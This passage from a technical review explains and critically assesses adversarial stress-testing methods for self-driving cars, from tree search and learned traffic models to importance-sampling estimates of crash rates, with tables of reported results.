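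Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree in which each branch is a sequence of these seeds. It extends a promising branch by one step, plays the rest of the run at random, and uses the result to update its estimate of every step along the branch. It returns more often to branches that have scored well, while still trying some it has rarely visited. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network that maps the current situation to a probability distribution over disturbances. The version researchers first tried on cars needs more access than tree search, because the network takes the relative positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrians as input.

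### A car approaching a pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared the two search methods on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. The car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead at a safe distance, modified to treat the nearest pedestrian on the road as the vehicle ahead. It did not respond to pedestrians who hadn't yet stepped onto the road. The adversary controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed.

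The researchers penalised each disturbance by how far it was from average behaviour, measured in standard deviations, instead of using log probabilities. Scores nearer to zero therefore mean a more ordinary run. The scores in brackets leave out the penalty for sensor noise, which tree search had trouble reducing to exactly zero.

| Pedestrians' distance from the middle of the car's lane | Tree search: simulator steps per run | Tree search: score | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: score |
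|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 2 m | 4.9 million | −131 (−71) | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One at 4 m | 18,500 | −38 (−15) | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| One at 2 m, one at 5 m on the other side | 16.1 million | −161 (−104) | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found a more likely crash than tree search did in all three scenarios. Its advantage in speed is less clear. Koren and colleagues report that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but they multiplied the tree search figures by 100, reasoning that a tester would need 100 runs to be confident in the result. Even with that adjustment, deep learning needed 43% as many steps in the second scenario, not less than 1%. A single tree search found a crash there in about a fortieth of the steps that deep learning took, though a less likely one.

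The second scenario also produced the only useful crash. The pedestrian walks at a steady pace, which is why the score is so close to zero. By the time they step onto the road, the car is too close to stop. Koren and colleagues blame the car and suggest it should watch for people beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turns towards the car and walks into it, so there is nothing for an engineer to fix.

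"Most likely" also depends on a crude model of pedestrians, in which they hold their course on average whatever the car does. Koren and colleagues leave a more realistic model to future work. If real pedestrians usually stop or look up when a car approaches, the score overstates how likely they are to walk steadily into its path.

### Unavoidable and repetitive crashes

Pedestrians who walk into cars are a general problem in these searches. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. They used tree search to find 25 failures, defined as a car coming within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. In all 25, the leading car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then moved too close to it. This happened because the reward counts any collision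 as a success and, once the search has found a fairly likely one, gives no extra credit for finding a different kind.

Corso and colleagues tried a separate remedy for each problem. To exclude crashes in which the car was blameless, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for assigning responsibility for a crash. The rules define a minimum safe distance to whatever is ahead. For a stationary obstacle and a car that reacts instantly, it is the braking distance $v^2/2b$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $b$ is the braking the rules require. Corso and colleagues set $b$ to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, so a car at 25 mph needs about 9 metres. If a pedestrian is closer than the safe distance both lengthways and sideways, the car must respond properly, for instance by braking at $b$ or harder if the lengthways gap was the last to become unsafe. Each time step in which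 it doesn't counts as improper, and the adversary gets credit for a crash only if the share of improper steps exceeds a threshold.

The experiment trained an adversary with each reward on a crossing with one pedestrian and sampled 1,000 runs from each. Under the original reward, most crashes were not the car's fault. Under the new one, every crash included some improper driving by the car, and in most crashes it lasted more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it. The search now finds more relevant failures, but only those that match the chosen definition of fault. The adversary would get no reward if the car stayed within the rules but drove into a situation that a careful human would have avoided.

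To reduce repetition, Corso and colleagues added a bonus for each crash in proportion to how far its trajectories were from those of earlier crashes. With this bonus, the 25 failures in the scenario with two cars and two pedestrians included four in which the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car followed too closely. The other 15 were still the pedestrian's fault. They left combining the two remedies to future work.

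Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version of their method, which runs two systems in parallel and searches for the most likely sequence in which the system under test fails and a baseline system does not. Engineers can use it to check whether a software update has introduced new faults. It should also filter out most unavoidable crashes, since the baseline would crash too, much as a regret-based reward gives an adversary no credit for a scenario that no driver could survive.

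### A driver that passed its tests

*Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) reported a more informative test than the crossing experiments, which attacked a simple formula with a known weakness. It used two neural networks from earlier work that follow another car on a motorway at a distance of two seconds. One had learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Each had already driven for ten hours in simulation without crashing, behind a car that performed manually designed manoeuvres, including emergency ones. The imitation network looked safer because its gap never fell below 1.7 seconds, while the other's fell to 1.1 seconds.

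The researchers then replaced the car in front with an adversary that could only accelerate and brake. To keep its behaviour plausible, they limited braking to 6 metres per second squared and kept its speed within motorway ranges. Its reward grew as the gap between the two cars shrank. Over 50,000 five-minute episodes against each driver, the imitation driver crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement learning driver 16 times, reversing the ranking from the earlier tests.

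The crashes revealed that the imitation driver accelerated to close any gap longer than two seconds, even if the car ahead was already braking. In one attack, the adversary slowed down, sped up again to open a gap, waited until the imitation driver was accelerating hard, and then braked as hard as it could. A human is unlikely to do this deliberately, but a driver who speeds up and then sees a traffic jam might do something similar. The system under test is also clearly at fault in these crashes, because it hits the car in front.

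The reinforcement learning driver's 16 crashes all occurred in trials where the adversary could exceed 30 metres per second, the highest speed in the driver's own training. It had no crashes in the 25,000 episodes where the adversary could not exceed that speed. These results suggest, but fall well short of proving, that the driver can handle slower adversaries. Each training run settled on one kind of attack, so other kinds may have gone untried. In one of the faster settings, the first crash came on average at episode 2,451 of 2,500, so a slightly shorter search would have found almost no crashes.

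In *Learning to Collide* (2020), Ding, Chen and colleagues used an adversary that makes all its choices before the run begins. It sets a cyclist's position near a junction, the direction the cyclist faces, and how close the ego vehicle must come before the cyclist starts moving. Small neural networks choose these values one after another, so the direction can depend on the position. The adversary loses reward in proportion to the cyclist's distance from the ego vehicle, gains 10 for a collision, and loses 20 if it places the cyclist within three metres of the ego vehicle's route.

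In 30 tests with different routes and speeds, this adversary caused crashes more often than random sampling did. It also outperformed scenarios that people had designed for a driving competition, which caused crashes only at some of the speeds. The adversary put the cyclist on the left for left turns and on the right for right turns, which the researchers identify as blind spots for human drivers. But the car used a simple controller that follows a set path, so the result shows that an adversary can learn to time a collision and provides little evidence about capable driving software. The method also had the familiar problem of too little variety. Each trained adversary concentrated on one small region, even though cyclists from either side of the route could have caused a crash.

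### Changing a recording and its sensor data

These adversaries need someone to design the road and decide who is on it. Other researchers slightly alter recordings of real traffic, which gives them thousands of varied and mostly realistic scenes. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) did this for complete driving systems that rely on LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points.

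The method changes a nearby vehicle's path by adjusting its acceleration and steering within limits that a real car could manage. The altered vehicle may not hit other road users or collide with a car following the original human driver's path, so that path remains a safe solution to every scenario. The method then edits the LiDAR data by deleting the vehicle's old points, filling in the background it used to hide, and inserting simulated points at its new position, along with the shadow it casts on whatever is behind it. The driving system plans a path from the edited data. A search algorithm scores that path for collisions and other faults, then tries another change.

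Editing the sensor data matters because some failures begin in perception. A vehicle in a new position may hide a pedestrian or be harder to detect. In one of the four systems Wang and colleagues tested, the precision of vehicle detection fell from 82% to 73% in the altered scenes. An attack that gave the planner the true position of every vehicle could not have caused this drop.

The best search method, Bayesian optimisation, needed only 75 attempts per scene. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next attempt. Across 409 test scenes, changing one vehicle had these effects:

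| Driving system | Planned collisions in original scenes | In altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| Neural Motion Planner | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| Planner with learned and hand-written costs | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3, which predicts which areas will be occupied | 8.5% | 32.0% |

The high rates in the original scenes may partly reflect how the test was run. Each system received one second of data and planned the next five seconds, and the simulator executed the whole plan without giving the system new data. A real car would revise its plan many times in five seconds and could brake when the plan went wrong. The table therefore measures bad plans, and it is unknown how many of them would end in a crash.

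Scenarios also worked best against the system they targeted. Those designed against the imitation driver caused P3 to collide in 6.8% of cases, a lower rate than in the original scenes. Scenarios designed against P3, which had the fewest collisions in the original scenes, transferred better: the other three systems collided in 22 to 26% of cases. A library of crashes from one version of the software may therefore be a poor test of a different system.

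Wang and colleagues also retrained P3 on the altered scenes, using the human driver's original path as the correct answer. Its collision rate fell from 32.0% to 17.7% in altered test scenes and from 8.5% to 7.3% in original scenes. But training on difficult real recordings without an adversary reduced these rates to 21.1% and 7.0%, so using the adversary gave a further reduction only in altered scenes, from 21.1% to 17.7%.

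### Searching a model of traffic

Limits on acceleration and steering exclude physically impossible movements but still allow strange ones, such as a car swerving across two lanes and braking for no reason. Rempe, Philion and colleagues tried to exclude these as well in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. Their method, STRIVE, learns what normal traffic looks like and penalises departures from it.

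STRIVE trains a neural network on recordings to compress each vehicle's future motion into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and to turn such vectors back into trajectories. The network also estimates how probable each vector is, given the road and the recent past. To create a scenario, STRIVE starts from the vectors of a real scene and adjusts them for all vehicles at once to make some vehicle collide with the ego vehicle. The adjustment also aims to keep the vectors probable and prevent the other vehicles from hitting one another. Nobody has to pick the attacker beforehand, because the search concentrates on whichever vehicle is closest to causing a crash.

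The recordings contain no collisions, so a strict realism penalty made it difficult for any vehicle to cause one. Rempe and colleagues therefore relaxed the penalty for the vehicle most likely to hit the ego vehicle. The surrounding traffic stays close to normal, but the attacking vehicle, which matters most, has the weakest realism constraint.

A second search then keeps the other vehicles' trajectories fixed and looks for a path on which the ego vehicle avoids the crash. If it finds none, STRIVE discards the scenario. Like the rule-based expert in AlignADV, this search has access to every other car's future movements, so it may find an escape that a driver reacting in real time would miss.

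Rempe and colleagues attacked a rule-based planner that received the exact positions of all vehicles and replanned five times a second. Its collision rate rose from 1.2% in the original scenes to 27.4%, and the second search found a way to avoid 87% of the crashes. They also compared STRIVE with a simpler attack, modelled on AdvSim, which adjusts one vehicle's acceleration and steering directly. In this comparison, the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path.

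| Measure | Direct attack | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's acceleration (m/s²) | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| Attacker leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to the most similar real trajectory (m) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Improbability under STRIVE's traffic model | 963 | 323 |
| Crashes with an escape route | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE does better on every row, but the fourth row is weak evidence because STRIVE searched for trajectories to which its own traffic model assigns high probability. The first three rows don't depend on that model and show a real improvement, although the attacker still left the drivable area in about one scenario in nine.

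The attempt to improve the planner was less successful. Rempe and colleagues chose its settings, such as top speed and acceleration, by testing many combinations. With settings chosen on ordinary scenes alone, the planner crashed in 68.6% of unseen difficult scenes and 4.6% of ordinary ones. Adding difficult scenes to the tuning data reduced the crash rate in difficult scenes to 51.4% but raised it in ordinary scenes to 6.0%. They then gave the planner a second group of settings for dangerous situations and trained a network to decide when to use them. This brought the rate in ordinary scenes back to 4.6%, with a rate of 54.3% in difficult ones. Many of the remaining crashes happened because the planner couldn't change lanes. Tuning can't fix that limitation, though an engineer can discover it by examining the crashes.

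### Adjusting hostility at test time

STRIVE and AdvSim both fix the balance between hostility and realism in advance, through the weights in their scoring formulas. By 2025, researchers could fine-tune large pretrained models that predict how traffic will move so that they generate hostile behavior. Nie and colleagues did this with SAGE, a generator that lets the user change the balance without retraining.

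SAGE first samples a group of trajectories for the attacking vehicle and forms pairs in which one is better than the other. Any trajectory that stays within the rules of the map beats any that doesn't, however effective the second would be at causing a crash. Among those that follow the map, the better one has a higher combined score for hostility and realism. Fine-tuning makes the better trajectory in each pair more probable. Nie and colleagues train two models this way, one that puts more weight on hostility and one that puts more weight on realism, and then blend their network weights:

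$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{realistic}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{hostile}}.$$

Blending two networks like this often produces a useless one. They argue that it works here because both models started from the same pretrained network and haven't moved far from it. In one of their examples, as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the attacker goes from following its lane to cutting in sharply or braking suddenly.

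The SAGE experiments used recordings from Waymo's public dataset. The ego vehicle first replayed its recorded path, and in a second test a learned policy drove it. The baselines included a simple rule-based attacker and CAT, a 2023 method that picks an attack from a set of predicted trajectories. Lower penalties mean more realistic behaviour and fewer line crossings.

| Attacker | Crashes, replayed car | Crashes, learned driver | Behaviour penalty, replayed car | Line-crossing penalty, replayed car |
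|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100% | 65.6% | 2.80 | 7.72 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.94 | 9.08 |
| SAGE, most hostile | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.43 | 1.08 |
| SAGE, balanced | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, most realistic | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 | 0.95 |

We can learn little about driving from the first column of results, because a replayed car can't react. Against a driver that can react, SAGE's most hostile setting causes nearly as many crashes as CAT, with much smaller penalties. Crashes hardly increase from the realistic to the balanced setting, so most of the increase comes between the balanced and most hostile settings.

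How realistic the scenarios are depends on the measure. The behaviour penalty appears to be closely related to what SAGE learned to minimise, which favours SAGE in this comparison. Nie and colleagues also compared the distributions of speed and acceleration with those in real traffic, and SAGE often did worse than older methods. In its most hostile setting, against the replayed car, the distance between its speed distribution and the real one was 8.1, compared with 6.2 for an earlier trajectory-optimisation method. They take this as evidence that SAGE finds manoeuvres that are rare but coherent. That may be right, but the numbers would be the same if the manoeuvres were unrealistic in a way that the penalty misses. None of these measures establishes that a human driver would ever do what the attacker does.

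Drivers trained against SAGE improved against both it and other attackers. The table shows how often four learned drivers crashed in scenarios from each generator.

| What the driver trained on | SAGE scenarios | CAT scenarios | Rule-based scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| Rule-based attacker | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 45% | 46% |

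Every driver that trained against an attacker did better than the one that trained only on recorded traffic, even against attackers it had not seen before. But each did best against its own attacker, so testing a driver only against the attacker it trained with would exaggerate its safety. All the training and testing took place in one simulator, and even the best drivers crashed in about three out of ten scenarios.

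### Weather, light and sensor errors

An adversary can also change the weather instead of the traffic. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied adaptive stress testing to rain. They used a physical model to add rain to the LiDAR data from 123 recordings made in clear weather. The simulated drops remove some points, shift others and create false reflections. At each step, the adversary chose the rain rate and the random seeds to try to find the most likely sequence that would cause errors in the software that detects and tracks other vehicles and predicts their motion.

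A failure meant losing track of a vehicle, misplacing it by more than 2 metres, or being off by more than 15 metres in all five of the most confident predictions of its position. In heavy rain of 20 to 40 millimetres an hour, the adversary found a failure in 51% of the recordings, compared with 25% for random sampling. In lighter rain the figures were 32% and 22%. In a simpler test without rain, deleting 15 points from the front of one vehicle reversed its apparent direction, and the software predicted it would drive the opposite way. No car was driving during these tests, so they don't show whether such an error would lead to a crash.

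An adversary that controls the weather can win easily without revealing much. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, with an adversary that controlled the weather, the time of day and one other car. The adversary learned to create fog so dense that Apollo's perception stopped working properly, but it never caused the intended crash. *DeepQTest* (2023) limited its adversary to weather recorded in San Francisco. It still produced a collision with Apollo that was realistic by its own measures within 10.6 seconds on average, and it outperformed random testing.

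Comparisons with random testing need care. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated a 2023 study in which a learned adversary controlled a car, a pedestrian, fog, rain and the height of the sun. The driver was TransFuser, a neural network that had led the public ranking for the CARLA simulator. The original study reported that the adversary found more violations than random testing. The repeat study also found this on a straight road when it used the original software's default setting, with an average of 6.15 violations for the adversary and 1.70 for random testing.

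In the random tests, that setting registered a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero, so it missed many collisions that the simulator's sensors detected. With the sensors switched on, random testing found 6.20 violations. The two methods were also statistically indistinguishable on the other routes. The adversary had apparently learned nothing useful in four hours, partly because it was trying to cause six kinds of violation at once. Giamattei and colleagues then built an adversary with a single goal and a neural network in place of a lookup table, which significantly outperformed random testing.

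More recent attacks target networks that turn camera images directly into driving commands. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a computer-optimised pattern on a road in CARLA made the car stop and fail to complete its route. The attack worked only when the optimisation accounted for the simulator's lighting, and a patch of random noise didn't stop the car. In some of the driving systems tested, rules and controllers counteracted patches meant to change the steering, so an attack that fools the neural network doesn't necessarily change where the car goes.

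## Experiments that estimate how often a driving system crashes

Testers can also use an adversary to estimate how often a driving system crashes, if they use importance sampling to scale the crashes it causes down to their frequency in ordinary traffic. This correction is mathematically exact, but in practice the estimate depends on the adversary's design and on how well anyone can model ordinary traffic.

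### Weighting each crash

Let $x$ describe everything the background vehicles do in one run, from their starting positions to their last manoeuvre. Ordinary traffic produces $x$ with probability $P(x)$, and the adversary produces it with probability $q(x)$. Let $C(x)$ be 1 if the ego vehicle crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate in ordinary traffic is then

$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,C(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,C(x).$$

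The second sum is an average over runs drawn from $q$, in which each crash has weight $P(x)/q(x)$. To estimate it, the tester runs the adversary $n$ times, adds up the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, and divides by $n$. The expected result is exactly $p$, so the estimate is unbiased.

The second sum divides by $q(x)$, so the method works only if $q(x)$ is above zero for every crash that ordinary traffic can produce. To compute each weight, the tester takes the probability of a background vehicle's manoeuvre in ordinary traffic at each time step, divides it by the manoeuvre's probability under the adversary, and multiplies the resulting ratios together. The tester's own programs supply both probabilities, so the method doesn't require any knowledge of the driving software.

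Suppose the ego vehicle crashes in only two situations. A hard cut-in happens in one ordinary run out of a million, and hard braking by the car ahead in one out of two million, so the true crash rate is 1.5 per million. The adversary produces each of them in a tenth of its runs. A cut-in crash then has a weight of 1/100,000 and a braking crash 1/200,000. In 1,000 runs the tester should see about 100 crashes of each kind, and the estimate is

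$$\frac{100\times 10^{-5}+100\times 0.5\times 10^{-5}}{1{,}000}=1.5\times 10^{-6}.$$

If the adversary never brakes hard, the estimate settles at 1.0 per million, and the missing third of crashes cannot be detected from the data. If it brakes hard in one run out of ten million, the estimate is unbiased again but almost always too low. Of every 10,000 tests of 1,000 runs, about 9,999 would still give roughly 1.0 per million. The remaining test would contain a braking crash with a weight of 5 and give about 5,000 per million.

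Testers therefore want the weights to be as equal as possible. The variance of one run's contribution is

$$\sigma^2=\sum_x q(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\right)^2 C(x)-p^2,$$

which is zero if every run ends in a crash and every crash has the weight $p$. Such an adversary would reproduce the crashes of ordinary traffic in their natural proportions and leave out everything else. Nobody can build it without already knowing $p$, but it is the ideal that practical methods try to approach.

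Long runs make this difficult because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. A 400-metre run at 30 metres per second has about 133 steps of a tenth of a second. If the adversary had a 10% chance of intervening at every step, a run with no interventions would have a weight of about $1/0.9^{133}$, or 1.2 million. A single crash in such a run would ruin the estimate, so the adversary has to leave traffic unchanged at nearly every step.

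### An adversary trained to reduce the error

Feng and colleagues built their adversary around this constraint. At each step, a criticality measure estimates the chance that each background vehicle will soon collide with the ego vehicle. If none poses a threat, all of them drive normally. Otherwise, the adversary may control the most threatening one, and a neural network sets the probability of the hostile manoeuvre between 0.001 and 0.999. For example, if a cut-in has a natural probability of 1 in 100,000 at that moment and the network raises it to 1 in 100, the run's weight falls to a thousandth of its previous value if the cut-in happens and rises by about 1% if it doesn't.

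The rarity of crashes also makes it hard to train such a network. Dense reinforcement learning addresses this by deleting every step at which no available manoeuvre would noticeably change the chance of a crash, then joining the remaining steps as if they were consecutive. The first test used a simpler task, in which the adversary controlled the eight nearest vehicles on a three-lane highway and only had to cause crashes. The method removed 80.5% of the episodes completely and 99.3% of all steps. The adversary then learned to cause crashes, which it had failed to do on the full data.

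In one crash from this experiment, a vehicle cut in from the right and forced the ego vehicle to brake. Another vehicle, behind on the right, then changed lanes and caused the collision 2.8 seconds later. Dense learning deletes the 28 uneventful steps in between and joins the steps on either side, so credit for the crash passes directly back to the cut-in that made it possible.

For estimating a rate, a reward for crashes would be wrong, because the adversary might find one easy crash and repeat it. Feng and colleagues derived the reward from the variance instead. Let $q_\pi$ be the distribution of runs under the policy being trained and $q_b$ the distribution under a separate policy that collects the training data. Write $W_\pi$ and $W_b$ for the corresponding weights. Since $q_\pi W_\pi$ and $q_b W_b$ both equal $P$,

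$$\sum_x q_\pi(x)\,W_\pi(x)^2\,C(x)=\sum_x q_b(x)\,W_\pi(x)\,W_b(x)\,C(x).$$

The left side is the part of the variance that the adversary can change. The right side is an average over the training data. The reward for a run is therefore

$$r(x)=-\,C(x)\,W_\pi(x)\,W_b(x).$$

The adversary receives a penalty rather than a reward for each crash, and the penalty shrinks as its trained policy makes that crash more likely. The probabilities must add up to one, so the network can't raise them all. It does best by favouring the crashes that contribute most to the variance, which are the ones it currently produces too rarely relative to how common they are in ordinary traffic.

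When Feng and colleagues let the adversary collect its own training data, so that $q_b=q_\pi$, it caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. An adversary that rarely causes some type of crash collects little data on it, so training rarely penalises the adversary for neglecting it. The adversary's score can even improve when it avoids crashes that are hard to estimate. The network's lower limit of 0.001 presumably kept every such crash possible, but that makes little difference in a test of limited length, as in the braking example. Feng and colleagues prevented the underestimate by collecting data with a fixed policy that chose the hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time and otherwise followed normal traffic.

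On the two-lane highway, the ego vehicle crashed in $3.21\times10^{-3}$ of the runs with the trained adversary, or about one in 310. After weighting, the rate agreed with the $1.58\times10^{-7}$ measured in ordinary simulated traffic. The average crash therefore had a weight of

$$\frac{1.58\times10^{-7}}{3.21\times10^{-3}}\approx 5\times10^{-5},$$

or one twenty-thousandth of a crash. The weighted results also matched ordinary simulation on types of crash, impact speeds and near misses, within the precision of the test. The comparison used about 234 million ordinary runs, which at that rate contain only 37 crashes or so, and 3.15 million adversarial runs, which contain about 10,000.

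To bring the error within 30%, the adversary needed 91,000 runs on average, where plain simulation needs 190 million. Those 91,000 runs contain about 290 crashes. Thirty would have been enough if all the weights were equal, so the adversary is still well short of the ideal. The saving was similar on other roads:

| Road | Length of run | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs with the adversary | Reduction |
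|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway | 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway | 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway | 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | one pass | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

These counts leave out the simulation used to train the adversary, which ran on 500 processor cores. However, the same adversary gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model without retraining, about a thousand times faster than plain simulation. A company that tests a new software version every week could train one adversary and use it for many tests.

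### A real car among virtual vehicles

Feng and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware. The car drove on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. It was alone on each track, and a computer simulated the surrounding traffic. The computer tracked the car's position and sent it the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The estimates reached the 30% precision target after 156 tests at the first track and 117 at Mcity. Without the adversary, the same precision would have taken about 25 million tests at the first track and 21 million at Mcity.

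The test used real planning software, steering, brakes and tyres, but simulated traffic with artificial probabilities. The software received the other vehicles' positions by radio, so the car did not have to detect them with its own sensors. The researchers also replaced their data-based traffic model with a simpler one, made by adding randomness to standard formulas for following other cars and changing lanes. They expected the original model to require around 10,000 laps, which was too many for a university group. The track results show that the method can run on a real vehicle in real time, but they don't measure how often this car would crash on a Michigan highway.

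A sample of 117 or 156 tests is also small for a method that depends on covering every kind of crash. The confidence interval is calculated from the weights observed in those tests, so it can't account for a type of crash that never appeared in them.

### An earlier attempt with rendered cameras

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues had already applied importance sampling to a driving system that steers from camera images in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). Their simulator rendered about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, with five background vehicles. Neural networks trained to imitate drivers recorded on that road controlled these vehicles.

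Their adversary makes all its choices before the run starts. It selects the vehicles' positions, angles and speeds, plus 404 numbers inside the network that controls how they drive. To learn which choices are dangerous, they used the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current distribution.
2. Keep the most dangerous 1%, measured by how close in time the ego vehicle came to a collision.
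3. Weight these runs by how likely they are in ordinary traffic, and shift the distribution towards them.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

In scenarios drawn from the learned distribution, other cars boxed in the ego vehicle, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster. Many of the dangerous events were sideswipes because the program measured time to collision from the centre of the ego vehicle, and a sideswipe brings another car closer to that point than a front or rear collision does.

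The method produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. This is far below the factors in the thousands that Feng and colleagues reported, partly because the events were much more common to begin with. O'Kelly and colleagues also kept the adversary close to normal driving, since larger changes in about 500 dimensions would have made the weights unstable. For the camera-based driver, they estimated how many runs out of 100,000 would fall below each danger threshold, with these standard errors:

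| Time to collision below | Learned distribution, 50,000 runs | Plain simulation, 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 s | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

The learned distribution gives smaller errors in three of the four rows. But its estimates are lower in every row, and at 0.24 seconds the gap is about two and a half standard errors. These lower estimates could be due to chance, especially since the rows share most of their data. We would also expect them if the learned distribution rarely produced some kinds of dangerous event.

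Learning can also take so many runs that it cancels the benefit. In a preliminary experiment with a driver that used no camera, the search took 500,000 runs before the 100,000 that produced the estimate. For the rarest event, the standard error was 8.9 per million, whereas plain simulation would have reached about 4.5 per million with the same 600,000 runs. The search is worthwhile when events are much rarer than this, or when the tester can reuse the result.

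### When the traffic model is wrong

O'Kelly and colleagues state that the estimated crash probability is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution of ordinary traffic can be estimated. Feng and colleagues' claim that their estimate is unbiased has the same limit. They define unbiased as having the same expected value as a test in their simulated ordinary traffic. If that simulation misrepresents real traffic, the expected value will differ from the real crash rate.

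Return to the driver that crashes after a hard cut-in or hard braking. Suppose the traffic model says that a hard cut-in happens in one run out of a million, but real drivers do it in one out of 100,000. The true crash rate is then

$$10\times10^{-6}+0.5\times10^{-6}=10.5\times10^{-6},$$

while the test still gives 1.5 per million, a seventh of the true rate. The adversary still cuts in during a tenth of its runs and the car still crashes each time, so the simulation looks exactly as it did before. Only the weights are wrong. Running more simulations narrows the confidence interval around 1.5. If a crash requires two independent manoeuvres and the model makes each of them ten times too rare, its weight is a hundred times too small.

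Such errors are hard to rule out with data. A manoeuvre that happens once in a million 400-metre runs happens once in 400,000 kilometres of driving, so researchers would need to record about 40 million kilometres to observe it a hundred times. In practice, they fit a model to common behaviour and use it to extrapolate to rare behaviour. Yan, Zou and colleagues call achieving this level of realism a long-standing problem in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023).

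The way a simulation extrapolates from everyday driving to rare behavior can determine whether it produces any crashes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a network to predict how a vehicle will accelerate in the next fifth of a second, and studied how far real drivers depart from the prediction. Traffic models often assume that these departures follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). That distribution fits everyday driving adequately, but on average across their datasets it underestimated the frequency of departures of more than five standard deviations by a factor of about 70,000. They proposed a distribution in which probability falls much more slowly as departures get larger.

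They then simulated human traffic on German highways with each version. The bell curve produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although about 70 would be expected at the real rate they used for comparison, 2 per million miles. The other distribution produced 3.1 per million miles, which is statistically compatible with the real rate. An importance-sampling test based on the bell curve could have been unbiased and still have missed nearly all the danger. The other distribution has only been checked against the total crash rate, though, and opposite errors, such as too many rear-end crashes and too few dangerous cut-ins, could cancel out.

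*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) reports a similar contrast and describes the traffic model that Feng and colleagues later used in simulation. One driving program made 5 million runs in each of two kinds of traffic. It crashed 276 times among vehicles modelled on real data and never in the standard traffic of SUMO, a widely used simulator whose vehicles follow rules designed to prevent accidents.

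Testers can find out how much a doubtful assumption matters. If they store the manoeuvres from every run, they can change $P$, recalculate the weights and get a new estimate without simulating anything again. In the example, this would show that the result depends mainly on the frequency of hard cut-ins, which is therefore the number to measure more carefully. Recalculating can't reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of vehicles and the shape of the road, so their crash rate excludes crashes caused by fog, ice or a failing sensor.

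### Recent work on sampling and on commercial software

Much recent methodological work tries to find a better $q$. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) addresses systems that fail in several unrelated ways. A simple distribution stretched over two kinds of failure wastes many samples on the harmless cases between them, so the method searches a transformed space in which its samples fall closer to the failures. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) keeps problems with many variables manageable by combining several distributions that each vary in relatively few directions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds guarantees about the error after a limited number of runs. All three improvements take the ordinary probabilities as given.

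In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) used rare-event searches to test the commercial planner of a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. A vehicle cut in front of the truck while the adversary added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. In 300 runs each, adaptive stress testing caused a collision 94.6% of the time, and diffusion-based failure sampling did so 3.1% of the time. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far and uses it to produce new ones.

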